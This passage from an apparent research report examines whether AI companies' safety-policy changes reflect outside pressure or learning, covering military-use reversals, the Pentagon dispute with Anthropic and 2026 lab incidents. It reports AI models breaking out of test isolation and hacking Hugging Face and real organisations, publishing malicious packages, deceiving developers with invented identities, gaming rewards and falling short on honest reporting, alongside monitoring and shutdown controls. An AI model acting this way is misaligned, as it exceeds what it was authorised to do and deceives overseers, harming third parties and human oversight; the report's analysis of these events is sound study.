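| OpenAI | Usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" | Deleted the prohibition in January 2024 | A year before |
| Meta | Ban on military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for US agencies and their contractors on November 4, 2024 | 11 weeks before |
| Anthropic | Barred military applications | Announced a partnership to supply US defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024 | About 10 weeks before |
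| Google | 2018 pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance | Deleted the pledge on February 4, 2025 | 15 days after |

Three of the four reversals came before the change of government, so the new administration cannot have caused the trend. Meta announced its exception the day before the presidential election. Only Google deleted its pledge after the inauguration, and Google's business had changed more than two years earlier, in December 2022, when it won a place on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

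Anthropic's date is the least exact because the record shows a partnership rather than a change to the company's rules. Defense and intelligence agencies were already using Claude at some point in 2024.

The Biden White House's memorandum on AI and national security, issued on October 24, 2024, fits the dates better. OpenAI published a statement embracing national security work the same day. Meta made its announcement 11 days later, and Anthropic's partnership came within a few days of Meta's. Companies that had been wary of defense work said they were willing to sell to the government after it signaled that it wanted to buy. But OpenAI had deleted its prohibition nine months earlier, so the memorandum can explain at most the autumn announcements. Meta and Anthropic may also have been following OpenAI.

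A shared pressure explains these reversals more easily than it explains the framework revisions. All four companies moved in the same direction within 13 months, and they changed the clauses that had kept them out of a valuable market. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The companies' stated reasons were about geopolitics rather than their models. Google cited a "complex geopolitical landscape", and OpenAI cited adversaries' growing use of AI. These may be good reasons to supply a democracy's military, but they are not evidence about whether AI is reliable enough for war.

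On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the weapons pledge and published the framework revision with its broad competitor clause. Both changes could have the same cause, such as a decision to match what rivals were doing, or Google may have saved up its policy announcements for one day.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of shared political pressure came in early 2026, when the government made the same demand of every company that sold AI to the military. The facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed.

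In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to provide its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

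OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on February 28. After a public backlash, it added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. By May 1, Google had an agreement too. The same demand thus led one company to refuse and two others to sign agreements, though all three had won similar awards the previous July.

The court record includes private correspondence from the time of the decision, which is missing for most of the framework revisions. In emails to a Pentagon official between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's training and testing showed Claude was not safe for the two uses. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Those vendors' models probably have similar weaknesses,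 so the different responses more likely reflect what each company was prepared to lose than what each had learned.

The government's action created pressure but provided almost no information. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The District Court also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract after announcing the ban.

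Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect, too late to have caused a comprehensive rewrite. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun the previous fall, early enough that it could have influenced the decision to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic also faced the greatest threat and made the largest loosening revision, which is consistent with such an influence.

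The Pentagon dispute is a poor explanation for the particular promises that Anthropic dropped from its framework. The Pentagon objected to restrictions on two uses of Claude, and Anthropic kept both restrictions. The framework dealt with when Anthropic would train or release a dangerous model, which the Pentagon's demands did not concern. A company trying to placate the government would hardly have conceded something that nobody in the negotiations had asked for and then refused the actual request two days later. The dispute may still have contributed to the hostile political climate that Anthropic cited as a reason for its rewrite.

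The penalty imposed on Anthropic may matter more for what other companies do next. In the court's view, the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Every other supplier now has some idea of what a refusal could cost, so a penalty on one company can put pressure on all of them.

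The strength of that pressure depends partly on the courts. In August 2026, the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court, ruling on a designation under a different statute, found that Hegseth had acted within his authority. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

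### Pressure and information in the same event

The evidence for a shared cause would have been better if all four companies had loosened the same clauses soon after one event, and those most exposed to it had loosened them most. Even then, the event could have both put the companies under pressure and taught them something. DeepSeek's R1 probably did both, because it gave rival companies more to lose by delaying and reduced the harm that their own safeguards could prevent.

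It can be just as hard to tell whether a law caused a policy change. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, contributed to the European code. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. Both texts therefore drew on what companies already did or believed. When a later policy revision matches the law, the company may be obeying it, or the law and the revision may both come from the same professional opinion.

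The information companies most likely had in common is that their first thresholds didn't work. They wrote these thresholds in 2023 and 2024, when no model had come close to most of them. As models improved, every company would have discovered at about the same time which thresholds it could measure. Zhu traced 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds and found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from these clauses, as when DeepMind deleted the "2x" from its threshold for AI research. Three months after Anthropic described the ambiguity of its quick biology tests, OpenAI reported almost the same difficulty. It wrote that some evaluations can rule out a dangerous capability, but a model that passes them doesn't necessarily have it.

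Pressure would arrive at the same time as learning. A threshold doesn't constrain a company while its models are far below it. Once a model gets close, the company finds out both how hard the threshold is to measure and how expensive it would be to cross.

A company's replacement for an unworkable threshold is somewhat more informative. A company that still takes the danger seriously can apply the stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the capability. OpenAI reports having done this, and so did Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. DeepMind, by contrast, did not replace the number it deleted with another measure. It may have had good technical reasons for doubting the number, but the new wording also gives it more freedom to decide that a model falls short of the threshold.

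## Tightenings that follow a company's own model findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put stronger safeguards on a model because they could not rule out that it had a dangerous capability. Decisions like these are the best candidates for company-specific learning, where a company changes its policy because of what it found in its own models, tests or incidents. But a company can cite a finding to justify something it wanted to do anyway, so a case should count as learning only if it passes checks that it could have failed.

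### Four tests of own learning

A tightening is good evidence of own learning if it meets four conditions:

1. The company had a dated finding about its own model before it made the change.
2. The change addresses that finding.
3. Companies without the finding did not make the same change.
4. The change had a cost that the company would have avoided if it could.

Requiring the finding to predate the rule excludes reasons that a company thinks of afterward. If a company adopts a rule in April, a test report from March can explain it, but the company may have written a report from May to defend it.

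Counting only changes that address the finding excludes most changes caused by general pressure. A company that newspapers accuse of recklessness can respond with anything that sounds careful, such as a new advisory board, but a company whose model has escaped from a test environment has a specific reason to rebuild its test environments.

Comparing a company with its rivals rules out industry-wide shocks. A rival's policy change is evidence against company-specific learning only if the rival made the same change without finding the same thing in its own model. If it did find the same thing, the two companies may have learned separately.

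The cost test rules out promises that require little of a company, such as a commitment to keep running a safeguard it already has and likes. It doesn't rule out pressure, because a company that fears losing its customers will also make sacrifices to keep them.

Even together, the tests cannot fully separate learning from outside pressure. A finding that becomes public can embarrass the company, and the resulting pressure affects the same company, concerns the same risk and begins at about the same time as the learning.

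### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the biological threshold. The protections fit the finding because Anthropic had designed them for models past that threshold.

A month later, OpenAI described similar steps. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts as its models approached the "High" level in biology. Because OpenAI had a similar finding of its own, its response is compatible with each company learning separately.

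The evidence on cost is weaker, because Anthropic later said that it had implemented the protections at reasonable cost. But it has kept them, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) both commit Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. If the protections had been a gesture for the press, the February 2026 rewrite, which loosened 56 other commitments, would have been a convenient time to drop them.

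Anthropic applied its existing policy to Opus 4 without revising it. The policy already required ASL-3 protections for a model past the threshold, so a comparison of framework texts would show no tightening. The case does show that Anthropic followed a demanding rule when a finding triggered it.

Anthropic did not always respond to such findings by tightening its policy. In February 2026, two weeks after reporting a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, it dropped its AI research threshold. One plausible reason for the difference is that the research threshold was harder to comply with. The ASL-3 protections were manageable, whereas the threshold would have required an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned goals. If so, a company's response to a finding depends partly on the pressure it is under, and a policy change can't always be classified as either learning or pressure.

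In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The organizations were to use it to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic's finding was therefore at least partly sound, and the restriction addressed it.

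Anthropic released a safer version for general use in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic probably lost a good deal of revenue during the two months when its strongest model was not on general sale.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without applying or revising a capability threshold. Version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect that same month, lists four such thresholds, and none is about cyberattacks. The decision is good evidence that a finding can change what a company does, but it is not evidence that the finding changed the policy.

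### OpenAI from the Hugging Face breach to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's record in 2026 is longer. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company later called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

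OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Right after the breach, it stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

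The new safeguards fit the finding closely. OpenAI had been monitoring what it considered its riskiest research, but not every training run and test in which a model used tools. It extended monitoring to all of these for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest released model, and isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. That suggests its main failure was not applying good safeguards in its own laboratory, so one would expect it to learn to extend them there.

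On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

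Further tests confirmed the finding. Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two unreported flaws. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level.

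OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its estimate for monitoring was about 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power that a model uses when it runs). If a company has a fixed amount of compute *B* for a run and its monitoring, the run gets:

*B* / 1.2 ≈ 0.83*B*

So the company can do about 17% less of the monitored work. Forlini cites expert estimates that investigating the breach used another $4 million to $15 million of compute.

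The finding about Critical capabilities can't have delayed Astra's release by more than four weeks. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the August 7 announcement. The pause after the July breach may have added to the delay.

On September 20, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. These figures are from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert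 was false. If that rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. By November it had a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is a particularly clear match between a finding and a change, because the incident had shown that stopping a model was slow.

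On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether a model stays within what the user has authorized and the other whether it reports truthfully what it did (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

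### Which of OpenAI's steps changed a rule

The August 7 measures applied the rule in OpenAI's April 2025 framework that a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. Under this rule, development pauses only if the safeguards are not ready, although Forlini describes it as a promise to pause development. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, much as Anthropic had with Opus 4.

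The wider monitoring went further than that rule, covering every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. So OpenAI tightened its practice for these models without first changing its framework.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Jain's bar could come from the release rule in the April 2025 framework or from the requirement OpenAI introduced in August for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

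Only the announced rewrite would be a revision. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The company has since proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Until a new text appears, nobody can tell which commitments it tightens and which it loosens. It could well do both, as OpenAI's previous rewrite did.

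### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and has also added provisions on misalignment. No dated finding in one of its models can be tied to these additions. For manipulation, the company cited its research on how AI persuades people, which provides some information but is different from a test that shows a particular Gemini model doing it.

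Meta added loss of control to the risks its safety policy covers in April 2026, but that change can't be tied to a finding either, and California's law could explain it. Both companies may have had internal results that prompted their changes, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

| Case | Dated finding came first | Change fits the finding | No such change without the finding | Avoidable cost | Rule applied or revised |
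|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably; OpenAI acted on a similar finding | Some, though "reasonable" | Applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably; OpenAI limited Astra's cyber functions after its own finding | Probably, in lost sales | Neither |
| OpenAI after the July breach | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Practice went beyond the rule; revision announced |
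| Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Applied |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Google on manipulation, 2025 | None tied to it | – | No; other signatories of the European code added it | Unknown | Revised |
| Google on misalignment | None tied to it | – | Unclear | Unknown | Revised |
| Meta on loss of control, 2026 | None tied to it | – | Unclear; a new law covers the same risk | Unknown | Revised |

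In the table, the cases with the best evidence of learning are applications of existing rules or changes in practice, while none of the completed framework revisions is linked to a finding. The simple inference is about revisions, so these cases support it less than their number suggests.

Comparison with other companies is the weakest test for OpenAI, because it was not the only developer with such a finding. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. Rivals could also read about OpenAI's breach, so by August almost every company knew about the problem.

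### Findings that become public

OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach, but the breach also put it under pressure. Forlini notes that after the breach, several leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to pace AI development together, and that OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" for its own measures. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) linked the company's caution to resignations and to viral warnings from former researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic also faced a federal review process whose details were not public.

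OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It would be unlikely to say this if it wanted credit for learning from the breach, but it might if it wanted to seem in control.

One way to separate learning from pressure is to ask what outsiders knew when the company acted. They knew about the breach before OpenAI announced most of its response, so embarrassment could explain some of that response. The finding about Astra, however, came from internal tests, and OpenAI published it within a day, so critics could not have been demanding action on it beforehand. OpenAI also confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, which suggests that publicity was not the motive.

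But a company can also act to prevent bad publicity. After one breach, OpenAI's leaders had good reason to fear a second, especially from a model that was better at hacking. They learned from the tests on Astra both that the danger was greater and that a failure would hurt the company more. In Braun and Gilardi's terms, the same result changed both the effectiveness E and the payoff U of keeping the old safeguards. The Astra case therefore shows that a private finding was enough to trigger the change, but not that the company would have accepted the same burden in a year without a breach.

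The content of the measures also helps somewhat in telling company-specific learning from outside pressure. Companies responding to public pressure benefit mostly from measures the public can see and understand. OpenAI's changes included detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces, and the removal of shared services that a model could exploit. OpenAI announced these changes too, but a two-week pause alone would have drawn the same press coverage.

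### Findings that stay private

Outsiders can study only the findings that companies publish. Suppose a company has ten worrying findings in a year, changes its practice after four of them, and publishes those four and one other. It appears to have acted on 80% of its findings, when the true figure is 40%. Tests of whether a company learned from its own findings can't correct for this, because they start from a known finding.

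Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives a reason to take the problem seriously. OpenAI seems to have waited weeks to tell officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. When the company described its new protocols in August, it had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face breach, so Forlini thought it was difficult to say whether the protocols were adequate. OpenAI published a report eight days later, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, produced independent ones.

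Outside testing can also change the assessment of a model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra looked much better behaved than its predecessor. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

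Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that its output described as real. The two sets of tests measured different situations, so neither refutes the other. But someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have concluded that the company had found and fixed a problem.

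日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and that an internal safety group settles disagreements among staff. OpenAI may publish more findings as a result, but it still decides which ones.

### Restrictions that serve the company

A company can benefit commercially from restricting a model, because doing so advertises the model's power, lets the company offer early access to valued customers, and saves compute if the model is expensive to run. Anthropic may have had any of these motives for restricting Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected organizations, and reports of a model too dangerous to release reached many people who would have ignored an ordinary product launch. Epoch AI's mixed verdict is consistent with a real finding that was somewhat exaggerated.

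A compute shortage is a poor explanation for OpenAI's first pause. Siddiqui reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan. That shortage came after the release, so it can't have caused a pause in July or August. A company that wanted to save compute also wouldn't spend a fifth more on monitoring. The shortage could have made it easier to give up GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later, though nobody has reported that it did.

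Jackson expected some people to dismiss the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as hype, and gave two reasons to doubt them. Many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The decision would also have been damaging as marketing, because users were promising to switch to Anthropic and OpenAI lost a new model just before its annual developer event.

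OpenAI may still recover part of the cost. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the breach as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and urged governments to require all developers to secure their systems. A company that has already paid for such security gains from a law that makes its rivals pay too. But it would also want that law if it had simply learned that other developers faced the same danger, so the proposal doesn't help to distinguish the two motives.

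### Learning that loosens

All the cases so far are tightenings, and the simple inference treats only tightenings as learning, so it assumes that learning never loosens a policy. Suppose the companies make 20 changes. Ten come from learning, of which six tighten policy and four loosen it, and ten come from pressure, of which two tighten and eight loosen. An observer who counts every tightening as learning and every loosening as pressure will report eight cases of learning and 12 of pressure. Six of the 20 labels will be wrong, and the observer will wrongly conclude that learning always makes companies stricter.

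A fair method would apply the same tests to loosenings, but the cost test doesn't work for them because a loosening nearly always saves the company something. A reasonable substitute is to check whether the company gave up part of that saving, for instance by tightening a related rule based on the same evidence.

OpenAI's August 28 restart of its largest training run meets this standard fairly well. The company first set and implemented new security requirements. It restarted the run because it had evidence about its safeguards, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs where the work was unfinished.

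Anthropic's revisions between April and July 2026 are a better test because they changed the text of a framework. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 have the same four thresholds, but Anthropic made substantive changes to the wording of two of them.

| Threshold | Version 3.1 (April 2) | Version 3.4 (July 8) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel biological and chemical weapons: help from the model | It can significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support | It can replace a specialist of whom the world has only a few hundred | Looser |
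| Novel biological and chemical weapons: scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tighter |
| AI research: baseline for a doubled pace of progress | The pace expected without AI's contribution | That pace and the fastest sustained pace observed without it | Looser |
| AI research: what follows if the trend continues | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely to" | Looser |

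The change to the weapons threshold looks like learning from trial. "Significantly help" is hard to test because almost any capable model helps somewhat. Under the new wording, the test is whether the model lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator can design a trial around that. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm that counts, which partly offsets the looser wording. Under Zhu's rule, a mixed change like this would still count as a weakening.

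The AI research threshold has no such compensation. Let *e* be the yearly pace of progress that Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to its research, and *o* the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations under those conditions. In version 3.1 the threshold was 2*e*. In version 3.4 it is:

2 × max(*e*, *o*)

The new threshold can never be lower than the old one. If *e* is 1 and *o* is 1.3, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.6, and a company whose models are improving at a pace of 2.3 no longer exceeds it. Doubling was already a demanding threshold. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency, and doubled progress is an 81-fold gain.

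There is a good technical reason for the change. Nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI's help, and the estimate becomes less reliable as AI does more of the research, whereas the fastest past pace is on record. But a company that was close to the threshold and wanted to avoid it would have made the same edit, and both changes to the clause favor such a company.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, four months after version 3.4, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, because a company that had reworded the clause to stay below the threshold could easily have waited for firmer evidence.

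## Shared tightening in late 2026 and learning from another company's incident

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened how they test and train their models, and on September 29 all four companies signed the same safety commitments at the White House. If joint loosening is a sign of industry-wide pressure, joint tightening should count as one too. But the tightening could also reflect learning from a single incident. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and every other developer could read about it and check its own tests.

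### What the four companies did

A dash in the table marks a month with no publicly known step of this kind.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Discloses the Hugging Face breach (21st) | Stops its cybersecurity tests (23rd) and reports three incidents (30th) | – | – |
| August | Announces a pause and a rewrite of its framework (18th) | Says its most capable models need no pause (14th), then reports new controls (31st) | – | – |
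| September | Pauses training again (20th) and signs the White House Accord (29th) | Reports a fourth incident (9th), promises embedded evaluators and signs the Accord | Signs the Accord | Signs the Accord |
| October | Resumes training (1st) | – | Assesses a new model under its April framework | – |
| November | Describes new controls for stopping models | Announces a training delay (30th) | – | – |
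| December | Agrees to deadlines under the Accord (3rd) | Agrees to the same deadlines | Agrees to the same deadlines | Agrees to the same deadlines |

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognizing that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

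On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, from its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. The same month, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

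In mid-August the two companies seemed to take different approaches. On Friday the 14th, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI announced its pause the following Tuesday.

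The contrast was smaller than it looked. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments "for several weeks" and had since resumed most of it. The pause almost certainly included mid-August. The two statements don't contradict each other, since one was about the company's most capable models in general and the other about particular training environments. But dating the changes by their announcements would make it look as if OpenAI tightened alone on August 18, when Anthropic had probably already paused some of its own training.

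The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the first step all four companies took together. Nvidia and SpaceX also signed it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signers promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems, hire outside assessors, and have a board committee review progress. The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and it takes the place of legislation that President Trump opposes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies must hire auditors by December 31. *White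 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January.

As far as public documents show, none of the four companies published a revised safety framework during these months. Anthropic's latest version took effect on July 8, thirteen days before OpenAI's disclosure. Comparing framework texts would therefore show no tightening between August and early December, although two of the companies had changed their practices considerably.

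### Three explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Order | Content | Companies that had no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company learned from its own incident | Each company's changes follow its own incident | Repairs to whatever failed there | Change nothing |
| All of them learned from OpenAI's incident | All changes follow July 21 | Protection against models that break out of sealed test environments | Also change, if they run similar tests |
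| All of them responded to the government and the public | Changes follow official demands or bad publicity | Steps that outsiders can see, or that officials asked for | Also change, if they face the same demands |

Anthropic's incidents began in January, but the company didn't know about them for six months and so changed nothing in response. The two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed them either. Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It learned from a finding about its own models, but it might never have made that finding without OpenAI's incident. A researcher who recorded "own incident, July 2026" for Anthropic would correctly describe the finding but leave out what prompted it.

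The content of Anthropic's changes also points to both sources. In its own incidents, the machines were online by mistake, so its models had not escaped from anything. The natural lesson was to check every environment before a test and to state in the prompt which systems are off limits, and Anthropic now requires outside testers to do both. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and had its own models look for ways out. It cited OpenAI's disclosure that models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed environment as a reason for that kind of work. Anthropic's own incidents alone would have given it less reason to strengthen isolation.

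None of the three explanations covers the changes Anthropic made earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and over 10% of those in use turned out to have problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported the reassignment as news when it covered the August 31 post. Anyone relying on the news coverage would date the reassignment several months too late and count it as a response to the summer's incidents.

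Google DeepMind and Meta should provide the best test if neither had an incident of its own to learn from, but it isn't clear that this is the case. Axios wrote that "every major AI lab" had reported recent cyber incidents, but described only those at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google and Meta had none, their apparent inaction over the summer fits the view that companies learn mainly from their own failures. But they may have changed their test environments without saying so, since a company with no incident to disclose has little reason to announce such changes.

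Pressure explains the Accord better than it explains the changes in testing, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic had made by the end of August, four weeks before the signing. The Accord's provisions are also general enough to suit almost any safety problem. They are Meta's only publicly known tightening in this period. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google is also working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

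The government also probably wasn't pushing hard for caution. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms offered to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Public pressure is harder to dismiss, since it began with the disclosure on July 21 and continued throughout.

The Accord was partly a response to the incidents. Officials, like the companies, learned of the danger from OpenAI's breach, and they then asked all the companies for promises. The breach therefore gave the companies information in July and led to political pressure on them in September. The Accord will also produce more simultaneous changes, since all six companies have to hire auditors by the same date.

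### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

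The company's chief executive says that no incident prompted the delay, and he named no test result that did. This fits poorly with the simple inference, which would count the delay as learning from the company's own findings because its rivals announced no similar tightening that week.

The delay could still reflect what Anthropic had learned since the summer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the agents in OpenAI's breach had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the breach had happened to it. Anthropic's denial that an incident triggered the delay in November is compatible with its having learned from another company's incident in July. The public record also can't rule out that Anthropic wanted to look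 responsible while Congress was considering legislation.

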